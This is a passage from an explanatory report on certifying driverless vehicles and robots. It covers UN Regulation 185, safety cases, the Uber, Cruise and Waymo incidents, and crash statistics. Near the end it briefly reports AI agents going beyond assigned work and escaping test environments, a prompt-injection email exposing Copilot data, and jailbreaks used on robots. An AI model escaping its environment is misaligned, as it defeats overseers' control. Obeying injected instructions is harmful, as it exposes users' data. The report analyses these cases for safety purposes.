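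People also disagree about who should do the audit. One proposal is for the same authority to certify the management systems and approve the vehicle, which should make it easier to notice when the shuttle's safety case doesn't match the company's processes. Carmakers and suppliers object that they would have to get the same management system approved two or three times.

The manufacturer must show that its test environments, including simulations, are credible. The assessor then runs confirmatory tests. Under a European Commission proposal for the guidance, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor may choose scenarios based on the system description, the safety concept and the claims in the safety case, and may run them in simulation if the tools are capable of it. An assessor who doubted claim 1 could test it by pulling a dummy pedestrian into the shuttle's path at 12 lux.

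These tests can reveal a flawed safety case, but passing them doesn't prove that the case is sound. A shuttle that hit one dummy in ten would have a 35% chance of passing ten tests, although its failure rate would be thousands of times the limit in the main claim.

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report certain occurrences. The draft guidance contains templates for these reports and thresholds for deciding which occurrences are critical. The vehicle must also store safety-relevant data. A May 2026 proposal for the GTR, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, specified images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. At 25 km/h the shuttle covers about 49 m in 7 seconds, so the images would show the parked van and the child behind it, but not that a remote operator had cleared the shuttle ten minutes earlier to continue.

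Regulation No. 185 still has gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, on 30 September 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a list of requirements that have no assessment instructions and assessment instructions that match no requirement. Two assessors could therefore check different things under the same regulation. The European Commission has proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, which would be relevant to a town where 100 shuttles can stop at once.

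Japan has raised the problem of "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model performs the whole driving task from perception to decision. The small safety case above makes separate claims about detecting a pedestrian and commanding the brakes. If a single network does both, nobody can easily tell after a crash which claim was false. The manufacturer could instead make one claim about the whole response, but it would lose the chance to find a weakness in one part before it hurts anyone.

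The UN group also has to decide how to treat bought-in software. According to British officials, approving a driving system separately from the vehicle could let a supplier have its system assessed once for several vehicle types. But the supplier might withhold information from the vehicle maker, and it could be unclear who was legally responsible for what.

### When the rules take effect

News reports gave different dates for the start of the new rules, partly because the two texts follow different procedures. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that the forum formally establishes a GTR by vote. GTR No. 26 has therefore existed since June, but a manufacturer has no duty under it until a country brings it into national law.

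Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect until its six-month objection period ends on 30 January 2027. To block it, more than a fifth of the parties would have to object, which means at least 13 if there are still 62. Under the United Nations notice, a party can also opt out individually, or agree to the regulation but say that it won't start applying it on that date.

The secretary of the UN working party told AFP in June that he expected entry into force in January 2027, which fits the notice. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European suppliers' association, gave late 2026 or early 2027. In early October 2026 the objection period had almost four months left, so Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force anywhere and could no longer enter into force in late 2026.

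The regulation's wording is largely settled. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) identifies the adopted version as the main proposal plus a set of June corrections, most of them editorial, though some changed the requirements on fallback and data recording. The guidance adds no obligations but explains what evidence would satisfy the existing ones. Its drafters plan to submit it in November 2026 for adoption in March 2027, so for some weeks authorities may have to apply the regulation with only draft guidance.

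### Four routes to the road

In UN and EU type approval, an authority examines a vehicle type before the manufacturer sells it. Under the 1958 agreement, the shuttle maker could obtain approval in one participating country and sell the type in the others without further technical checks. When Switzerland asked during the drafting whether a provision on the competence of approval authorities also applied to countries that receive approvals, the British representative answered that it applied only to the authority granting them. A town may therefore depend on assessors in a country it has no influence over, and manufacturers may be tempted to look for the most lenient authority.

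electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) stresses that type approval under the UN rules does not automatically allow driverless vehicles on public roads.

The EU already has its own rules, under which the manufacturer documents that the ADS is free of unreasonable risk and that the company has a safety management system. Their cap of 1,500 vehicles per type per year would let the shuttle maker supply 15 towns a year with fleets of 100. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188*, published in June 2026, lifts the cap only for automated valet parking. According to the European Union, EU law adopts UN regulations either as requirements or as alternatives to its own legislation. The EU's choice between the two for Regulation No. 185 will affect whether the manufacturer has to prepare one set of evidence or two.

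Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a second stage, called authorisation. Its design follows recommendations from the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform. Under the scheme the UK government described before the Act, an authority would decide which of a vehicle's features count as self-driving. It would also check the reputation and finances of the company putting the vehicle forward, which could be the vehicle maker, a software designer or a joint venture. That company would remain answerable for how the vehicle drives. A vehicle with no one on board to take over would also need a licensed operator.

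The Act requires a statement of safety principles that aims to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent drivers and to improve road safety overall. The UK government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation* (2026) opened the draft principles to comment in June, so the British standard was not yet final.

In the United States, no federal official approves a vehicle before it goes on sale. The manufacturer itself certifies that the vehicle meets federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, not how well software drives. NHTSA can investigate and require a recall afterwards, and states can demand permits. A manufacturer can therefore launch quickly in a permissive state, and the first real test of its safety case may take place among people on public streets. In July 2026, NHTSA opened work on new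 voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management. The comment period runs until July 2027.

China told the UN working party in January 2026 that its national regulation would build on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions. Its July standard for Level 3 vehicles, which includes the rule about changing lanes while stopping, is an example of this more detailed approach. A specific requirement is easier to test than a general argument, but it can become outdated or fit some vehicles badly.

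| Route | Who decides before use | Main basis | Main limitation for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Approval authority in one participating country | Safety management, safety case and tests | Not yet in force; each country still controls access to its roads |
| EU rules | Approval authority in a member state | Documented absence of unreasonable risk, safety management and tests | Cap on numbers, except for valet parking |
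| Britain | Approval authority, then authorisation authority | Safety principles and the fitness of the company | Principles still in draft in June 2026 |
| United States | Manufacturer, plus some states | Federal equipment standards | No federal review of the safety case before launch |
| China | National authorities | National standard based partly on the GTR | Separate, more detailed requirements |

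Most robotaxis operate outside the approval routes that require the most review beforehand. The International Energy Agency, as cited by The Straits Times, counted 8,000 robotaxis in private fleets in China and the United States at the end of 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. This doesn't show that either country's method is safer, since fleet size depends on investment and city policy as well as regulation.

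None of these routes requires ethical reasoning in the vehicle. The authorities examine how the shuttle behaves, what its makers know about the risks, and who is responsible. A vehicle can comply with the EU's clauses on unavoidable harm without representing any moral idea. The requirement to drive like a careful person also concerns behaviour. UL 4600 excludes the ethical aspects of a product's behaviour from its scope. A manufacturer could still install explicit ethical reasoning, but would then have to cover that software in the safety case.

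### Cases written to persuade

The main criticism of safety cases is that the author starts from the conclusion. An engineer whose job is to show that the shuttle is safe will tend to notice evidence for that conclusion and explain away evidence against it. Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method, has argued that this confirmation bias makes safety cases dangerous, and that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe.

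The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. He also found that the independent adviser had not checked the work properly. After his review, the government set up the Military Aviation Authority, which kept safety cases but wanted them done better.

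A persuasive case need not contain any false statement. Suppose the shuttle's true rate of late detections is exactly the 2 in 100,000 that claim 1 allows. A trial with 150,000 pedestrians then has a 5% chance of producing none. If the company runs five such trials and reports only the best, its chance of having a clean result to show is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

An assessor who sees only one trial can't tell whether engineers ran others and left out the results. The safety management system should therefore require engineers to register each trial before it starts and include all the results in the safety case.

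A defeater is a fact that would make a claim false or show that the evidence doesn't support it. For every claim, the team lists possible defeaters, investigates them, and records what it finds. For claim 1, the list might include darkness, dark winter coats, and staff missing the same pedestrians the shuttle misses. The record should include doubts that nobody could resolve, because if there are none, it is more likely that the team didn't look hard enough than that the shuttle is perfect. The company can also pay a separate team to try to refute the case, with a reward for each serious defeater it finds. This takes time just before launch, when managers least want to spend it.

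Manufacturers commonly choose and pay the technical bodies that examine their vehicles, so an assessor who rejects too many cases may lose customers. An authority could reduce this pressure by assigning the assessor itself and collecting the fee. However, few people understand these systems well enough to assess them, and many of those who do have worked for the companies. Haddon-Cave's findings suggest that independence does little good unless the assessor has time to read the evidence.

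Publishing a safety case can help outsiders find defeaters that insiders overlook. A parent who walks home from school in December might notice the words "from June to August" sooner than an engineer would. Some companies have published part of their reasoning. In 2021, Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, put the framework of its safety case online. The framework shows the structure of Aurora's claims but not most of the evidence. Companies have reasons to withhold some evidence, including trade secrets, the privacy of people in the recordings, and the risk of helping someone attack the vehicle. Those reasons don't apply to the claims, the conditions of each test, the number of failures or the list of open doubts, so before signing the contract, a town could require the shuttle maker to publish these.

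## Monitoring the system after approval

A safety case describes the shuttle, the town and the staff at the time of writing. Later, the manufacturer may update the software, a school may open beside the route, or the staff who check the road for leaves every morning may start skipping the far end. Approval is therefore provisional, and the authority can narrow or withdraw it if the assumptions behind it stop being true.

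### Which events reach the regulator

Crashes are the easiest events to monitor because companies usually must legally report them. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near a school in California. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), a mandatory crash report prompted the agency's investigation.

Dangerous events are easier to miss when there is no crash. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the reason for an earlier investigation. The car in that case had passed a bus without hitting anyone, so there was no crash to report.

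Reporting rules can also leave out some kinds of harm. The Czech news article *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*, from Centrum.cz, describes how an empty Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, in March 2026. The ambulance had to take another route, and a police officer moved the car by hand. A system that counted only collisions would miss this incident, which involved the same loss that the shuttle team left off its list.

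California expanded its monitoring in July 2026, when new rules allowed police officers to write a notice of noncompliance if they see a driverless car break a traffic rule. The manufacturer must send the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 if somebody could have been injured. The DMV can use the notice as grounds for restricting the fleet, though the notice itself is not a fine.

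### Indicators that test the safety case

A manufacturer that waits for reportable events learns about a false assumption only after something has gone wrong. It can learn earlier by attaching an indicator to each claim in the safety case, meaning a measurement with a limit that triggers a review. UL 4600 asks for indicators of this kind. For the shuttle, a few of them might be:

| Claim or assumption | What the operator measures | What triggers a review |
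|---|---|---|
| The sensors detect a pedestrian too late in at most 2 in 100,000 encounters | Late detections, found by comparing the shuttles' logs with roadside cameras | Two in one month |
| A pedestrian steps out in front of each shuttle about once a day | Encounters per shuttle per day | A monthly average above 1.5 |
| The shuttle stops within 10 m | Distance covered in every hard stop | A single longer stop, or a steady rise |
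| Staff inspect the whole route every morning | Satellite log of the inspection van | Any section missed |

The fleet has about 3,000 encounters a month. If the first claim is true, it should average at most 0.06 late detections a month, and two in one month would happen by chance about once in 47 years. Two late detections in a month are therefore strong evidence against the claim, even if neither pedestrian was hurt or noticed anything.

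The second indicator is the rate of encounters, which depends on the town. If teenagers start jumping in front of the shuttles and encounters triple, collisions will triple too, even though the shuttles handle each encounter as well as before.

A low limit leads to reviews of harmless coincidences, and after enough of these the staff may stop taking reviews seriously, while a high limit lets a real problem continue for longer. The roadside cameras cover only part of the route, so the operator also has to allow for late detections that nobody saw.

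After a review the manufacturer can change the software, shrink the ODD or take the shuttles off the road. In the United States a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must also file a recall with NHTSA. A robotaxi company can usually fix the defect by sending new software to the whole fleet, without taking the vehicles to a garage. NHTSA can later open a "recall query" to examine whether the remedy worked.

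### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an SUV operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can make recommendations but not enforce them, investigated. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the SUV as a test vehicle with a driving system still in development. A human operator sat behind the wheel because Uber did not yet trust the system to drive alone. The case shows what certification is meant to catch, but it can't show that certification fails, because nobody had certified the system in any of the ways described so far.

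The sequence below comes from two accounts of the crash, Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn’t Designed to See Jaywalkers* and *Blind Spot*.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.6 to 1.5 s | The software changed its classification several times and restarted its tracking of her each time |
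| 1.5 s | She was partly in the SUV's lane. The software treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her |
| By 1.2 s | The software identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan |
| 0.2 s | The SUV sounded an alert and began to slow down gently |

The changing labels mattered because the software predicted an object's path partly from its past positions. Each change erased that history, so the software repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object. Transport Topics also quotes the finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

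The delay between 1.2 and 0.2 seconds before impact was deliberate. The system raised many false alarms, so Uber's engineers made it wait one second before acting, during which the operator was supposed to take over. At 1.2 seconds, the SUV was about 21 m away and moving at 64 km/h. In a simplified calculation, braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have cut its speed at impact to about 16 km/h, while braking one second later would have cut it only to 59 km/h. The engineers had made a value judgement in the design, accepting weaker protection in real emergencies in return for a smoother ride and fewer needless stops.

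That judgement was defensible only if the operator was watching the road. According to Fortune (2019), she was watching a video on a mobile device. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut its crews from two people to one. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan, and it had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car. The NTSB concluded that an inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash.

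Moral reasoning would not have saved Herzberg, because the software had no stable representation of a person walking into the lane for a moral theory to work on. Better hazard analysis probably would have saved her. An analyst using STPA has to ask what happens if the command to brake comes too late, and the one-second delay is an obvious example. An analyst looking for triggering conditions under ISO 21448 would almost certainly include people who cross between junctions. Better management alone might have been enough, because a second crew member or a check on the operator's attention could have made up for the software's faults. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

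### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had permission to carry passengers in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her again. CarExpert reports that the taxi's software misclassified this as a side-on collision, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop, with the woman still underneath. According to Cruise's own summary, the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

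Pulling over after a minor bump is usually sensible, because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause a second crash. The manoeuvre was a way of reaching a minimal risk condition, but its safety depended on the software having correctly classified the first collision. Wrongly pulling over was a worse mistake than wrongly staying in the lane. Suppose a car left standing in the lane leads to an injury once in 2,000 stops, while moving a car with somebody beneath it always causes one. Pulling over is then better only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 2,000. After a collision with a pedestrian, no existing sensor could justify that much confidence that nobody is there.

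The car's software had no information that a person was under the car. Driving on in that situation is wrong under every ethical theory, so the software did not need to choose between theories. It needed either a sensor that could detect her or a rule that the car stays stopped after any contact that might involve a person until a human has checked. The shuttle's STPA table included the hazard of moving off while a child stands at the bumper, and a similar analysis could have produced this rule.

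Better management would have mattered most in how Cruise disclosed the dragging. When Cruise met officials the following day, it played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging, but poor internet connections disrupted the video in some meetings. Nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud, though more than 100 employees already knew about it. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, which interviewed 88 people and reviewed over 200,000 documents. The firm did not find that the evidence established an intention to deceive, but it criticised a "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure, as quoted by Fortune (2024). According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, it also blamed poor leadership and an "us-versus-them mentality" towards officials.

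The finding on intent should be treated with some caution. Smith (2024), a legal scholar who studies automated driving, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. California's utilities commission, which also issues permits, took a harsher view. According to InsideEVs, the commission complained that Cruise had withheld information about the dragging and supplied no video.

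A regulator can stop a fleet from repeating an accident only if it knows what happened in the first one. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of the incomplete disclosure. In the three weeks before the suspension, other Cruise taxis were carrying passengers with the same fallback manoeuvre in their software.

### Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

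American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to report defects.

The software had long included a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove past to clear the road. The feature and the new predictions were each reasonable alone, but together they let a rule about courtesy override a rule that protects children.

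Monitoring worked quite well at first. Waymo identified the first known event itself on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October an internal committee decided to correct it before the next scheduled release. The correction reached all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and Waymo filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

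By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. The Robot Report quotes the district's account of one car that passed a bus "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle". The district asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district counted five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

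The best-documented failure after the fix happened at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, so the cars were still running at those hours. According to the preliminary facts in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

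Waymo's software change could not have prevented this. The change had corrected the order of priority between two rules, but this time a human had given the system the wrong answer to a factual question. Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning. Waymo claimed in December that its updated cars handled school buses better than people do. That may well be true, but a competent and careful driver would not have passed the bus.

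On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 of the vehicles. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the agency said most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars significantly and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is some evidence of progress, but schools closed for the summer during that period, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation and act on it. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

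Moral reasoning looks most relevant in this case, because courtesy and the safety of children really did conflict inside the software. A machine that understood why people stop for school buses might have seen that politeness to the bus driver was no reason to pass. But Waymo could get the same result by ranking one rule above the other, and did so. A system that reasoned explicitly would also have received the same false "No" in January. Hazard analysis offered more help, because it requires engineers who change a prediction method to retest it with every older feature that uses the predictions, and a list of unsafe control actions for the remote assistant would include a wrong answer about a school bus. A manager could also have kept the cars away from bus routes at school hours until the evidence was good, though this would have meant poorer service for other passengers.

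### Closed freeway lanes, 2026

A second Waymo problem is an even clearer example of provisional approval. In April and May 2026, its cars drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the recall described more than a dozen incursions and that freeway service resumed later in the year.

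On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an Italian report on the company's filings, lists eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury.

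On 11 November, the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" in a statement quoted by Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets and filed another recall on 19 November while still working on a permanent remedy.

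In effect, the regulator shrank the ODD and left the rest of the approval in place. This works immediately, even if no one understands the fault. To resume driving on freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars reliably detect work zones and emergency vehicles. A month without incursions would be weak evidence. If the target were fewer than one incursion per 1,000 closures, the cars would need to pass about 3,000 closures without an incursion, which Waymo can test with trained staff behind the wheel.

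As with Uber and Cruise, the first failure was in recognizing the situation. The hazard was well known by June, so the main question is what evidence persuaded Waymo's management to return to the freeways before the problem was solved.

### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo's overall record is nevertheless very good. EVwire summarises the company's figures for more than 220 million driverless miles up to the end of March 2026. The last three columns are calculated from these figures, so they are approximate.

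| Crashes involving | Fewer than human benchmark | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 94% (45 fewer) | 48 | 3 | 82–99% |
| An airbag deployment | 82% (306 fewer) | 373 | 67 | 77–86% |
| Any injury | 82% (707 fewer) | 862 | 155 | 79–85% |

The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for uncertainty in the human benchmark, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. Waymo uses human crash rates on surface streets as the benchmark, so the comparison does not show how its cars perform on freeways.

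The results for single cities are much weaker evidence. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 1.2, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30% chance of also having none.

The best peer-reviewed evidence covers fewer miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a study by Waymo's researchers, compares Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million miles with human benchmarks for 11 types of crash, built from police-reported crashes and state traffic data. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the main results as 85% fewer serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. The pedestrian figure suggests that passengers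 have not gained safety at the expense of people on foot.

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. The study found that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reduction was still 90% compared with drivers of recent cars that have modern safety equipment, so the newness of Waymo's vehicles explains little of the difference.

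All these studies have authors from Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses the crash reports that every American operator has to file, and it also shows that crashes at intersections have become a smaller share of the total. But it doesn't use mileage, so it can't confirm the crash rates. Most of these comparisons are also with average human driving, which includes people driving drunk or looking at a phone. The UN's standard of a careful and competent driver would be harder to beat, and nobody has measured how often such a driver crashes.

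### How a good average can hide a repeated failure

A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash figures in the table. If one such violation in 1,000 injured a child, a hundred violations would add an expected 0.1 injury crashes to Waymo's 155, which would be hard to detect.

Each individual passing would still be dangerous. Waymo has about one injury crash per 1.4 million miles, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of injury equals the risk the car normally creates in 1,400 miles of driving, but children would bear it within a few seconds. The failure also repeats across the fleet in a way that human mistakes don't, because all the cars run nearly the same software. The shared software makes the failure easier to correct than the habits of 3,000 separate drivers, if the company has found the right cause.

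An authority can therefore use both kinds of evidence. It can consider the fleet's average performance when deciding whether the fleet should exist at all, and the repeated failure when deciding where the fleet may drive next month.

Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate in 2022 at about 1.34 per 100 million miles, which would mean about three deaths in 220 million miles. The roads Waymo uses may be more or less deadly than the national average. At more than 4 million miles a week, its fleet passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles around the middle of 2026, but that threshold assumes no deaths. One death raises it to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million. Waymo's cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash, in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver ran into a line of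 stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. With so few deaths, the judgement of whether to count one like that can change the result. The software has also changed many times over those miles.

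## Recognising where the method stops working

Waymo's cars failed at an easily described job, carrying passengers on public roads without endangering people. Engineers can argue about how well a car does this job because they agree on what it is. A robot that does whatever its owner asks has no such agreed job, and neither does a software agent, a program that pursues a goal by itself using tools such as a web browser or an email account.

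The table shows how well four machines meet the five conditions drawn from the driverless metro. The warehouse robot runs on wheels and carries shelves around a closed site. The humanoid walks on two legs and takes spoken instructions. The entries are judgements, and a particular product could do better or worse.

| Condition | Warehouse robot | Robotaxi | Household humanoid | Software agent with internet access |
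|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can bound the situations | Yes: closed site, trained staff | Partly: mapped area, but anyone can enter the street | Hardly: any request, in any home | No: any task, and strangers can plant instructions |
| The machine can measure the harm | Yes: distance, speed, force | Mostly, though not a delayed ambulance | Only collisions and falls | Rarely: deleting a spare copy and deleting the only copy are the same operation |
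| A safe state is nearly always reachable | Yes | Usually, but not with a person under the car | No, if it is balancing or holding somebody | Sometimes, but stopping does not recall a sent email |
| People can settle value conflicts beforehand | Yes | Mostly | Often not | Often not |
| An accountable party settles them | Employer and integrator | Operator and regulator | Unclear: maker, owner, family or carer | Unclear: model developer, agent's maker or user |

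### Tasks that nobody can list

In a hazard analysis, analysts start from a function, such as braking, and work out how it could go wrong. The humanoid's function is to do what people ask. Suppose it can perform 200 actions, such as "pour" and "open", on 500 objects in 20 places. That makes 2 million possible requests, even before considering who is asking or why. Analysts who reviewed 1,000 a day would need five and a half years, and their list would be incomplete as soon as the owner bought a new kind of object.

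On the metro, stopping the train is an acceptable response to most situations that nobody listed. There is no such default for the action "pour". Pouring water into a glass is fine, but pouring it into a pan of burning oil can spread the fire.

Software agents also take many steps in a row. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, point out that a minor error early in a task can cascade into actions with serious effects. An agent that chooses one of 20 tools at each step can follow about 10 trillion different sequences in ten steps. Long tasks can be risky even if each step is quite safe. If one step in 10,000 does damage, a ten-step task goes wrong about 0.1% of the time, but a 5,000-step task goes wrong about 39% of the time.

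OpenAI had this sort of trouble with a model it had trained for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use produced new kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had not captured. The company paused access and built new tests from the failures. That is a sensible response, but it deals with unknown hazards only after they have appeared.

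Strangers can also add to an agent's tasks. Language models receive instructions and data in the same form, so a web page or an email can contain text that the agent treats as a command. Qi and colleagues describe a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, since patched, that let a specially written email expose private data without the user clicking anything. The equivalent for the shuttle would be a passer-by changing its destination by holding up a sign.

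In 2026, AI agents went well beyond their assigned work and broke out of test environments into other organisations, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

### One request on two days

Suppose Ruth, who is 82 and lives alone, tells her humanoid robot to bring her the white box from the bathroom cabinet. The robot walks 8 m at 0.5 m/s, picks up a 40 g box of heart tablets and puts it in her hand with a force of 5 N. On Monday she hasn't taken her tablet yet, so the robot helps her. On Tuesday she has forgotten that she took it an hour ago. The robot follows the same path at the same speed and with the same force, but a second dose could put her in hospital.

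The pallet arm's safety function measures the same values on both days, so no limit on speed, distance or force can allow Monday's errand and prevent Tuesday's. The days differ in what happened an hour earlier and whether Ruth remembers it.

The manufacturer could write a rule for this case that makes the robot keep a log and refuse to fetch the box twice within 12 hours. The rule fails if Ruth's daughter gave her the morning tablet from another packet, and it needs an exception if the doctor changes the dose. It also doesn't cover other requests, such as opening the bedroom window, which is harmless unless Ruth's two-year-old grandson is visiting and the flat is on the third floor.

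Instead of writing thousands of rules, the manufacturer could have a language model judge each request. Suppose Ruth makes ten requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. The model recognises 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly refuses 5% of the others. Over a year,

dangerous requests carried out = 3,650 × 1/1,000 × 10% ≈ 0.37,

harmless requests refused ≈ 3,650 × 5% ≈ 182.

Ruth would see about 55 needless refusals for each justified one, so she would probably learn to reword her requests until the robot complied. In 100,000 homes, the robots would carry out about 36,500 dangerous requests a year. Many of these would cause no harm, but a manufacturer could not call the risk small without knowing how many.

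### Tests of language models as robot controllers

Researchers have started to measure this kind of judgement. The best-known test is ASIMOV, which Google DeepMind introduced in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). "Semantic safety" means avoiding harm that depends on what objects and actions mean, rather than avoiding collisions. The researchers generated undesirable situations from real scenes and hospital injury reports. They then asked models whether particular actions were acceptable and compared the answers with people's.

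They also gave the models "constitutions", lists of rules in ordinary language. Roboticists had said in 2009 that they could not program Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics because the laws "are in English". A language model can at least read such a law. People wrote some of the constitutions and software generated the others. The software could also amend a rule when it found a case that the rule handled badly. Models using the best generated constitution reached 84.3% agreement with human judgements, more than models using human-written constitutions or none.

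The model and the people disagreed on nearly one answer in six. A safety case needs the rate of dangerous actions in a stated setting, and nobody can calculate that from an agreement score. A benchmark contains far more dangerous cases than an ordinary home does, and some of the disagreements may be needless refusals. The score also covers only answers to questions, so it doesn't measure whether the robot would notice the toddler near the window.

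*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), by Andrew Hundt, Rumaisa Azeem and colleagues, reports a harsher result. Several language models were asked to rate tasks that a robot might receive, some of them harmful, and every model failed in some way. Several rated taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane as acceptable. This is another form of Ruth's problem, because the robot would use much the same movement to put a cane away at bedtime as to strand its owner in a chair. The models tested are now old, and current ones may well do better, but a certifier would still want the test repeated on the exact model in the robot, and again after each update.

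People can also try to defeat the model's judgement. The ASIMOV paper cites earlier work in which researchers used "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, on commercial robots already in use.

### When stopping is the hazard

A wheeled robot that loses power stays where it is, but a humanoid on two legs can fall over. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report from a study group of the engineers' association IEEE, give the average height of current models as 163 cm and the average weight as 66 kg. If one toppled like a rigid rod, its head would reach the floor at

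v = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.63) ≈ 6.9 m/s,

which is 25 km/h, the same as the shuttle's top speed. The fall would release about 530 joules. A Class I industrial robot at its limits of 10 kg and 250 mm/s has about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy. A real humanoid would bend as it fell, so these figures are only rough, but the difference is enormous.

Engineers normally treat a robot arm as safe once its joints are braked and its power is off. Prather and Keller explain that this is not true of a humanoid, because engineers must assume any locked pose is unstable. They also argue that manufacturers cannot entirely prevent instability hazards in such robots and can only reduce the risk and assess what remains.

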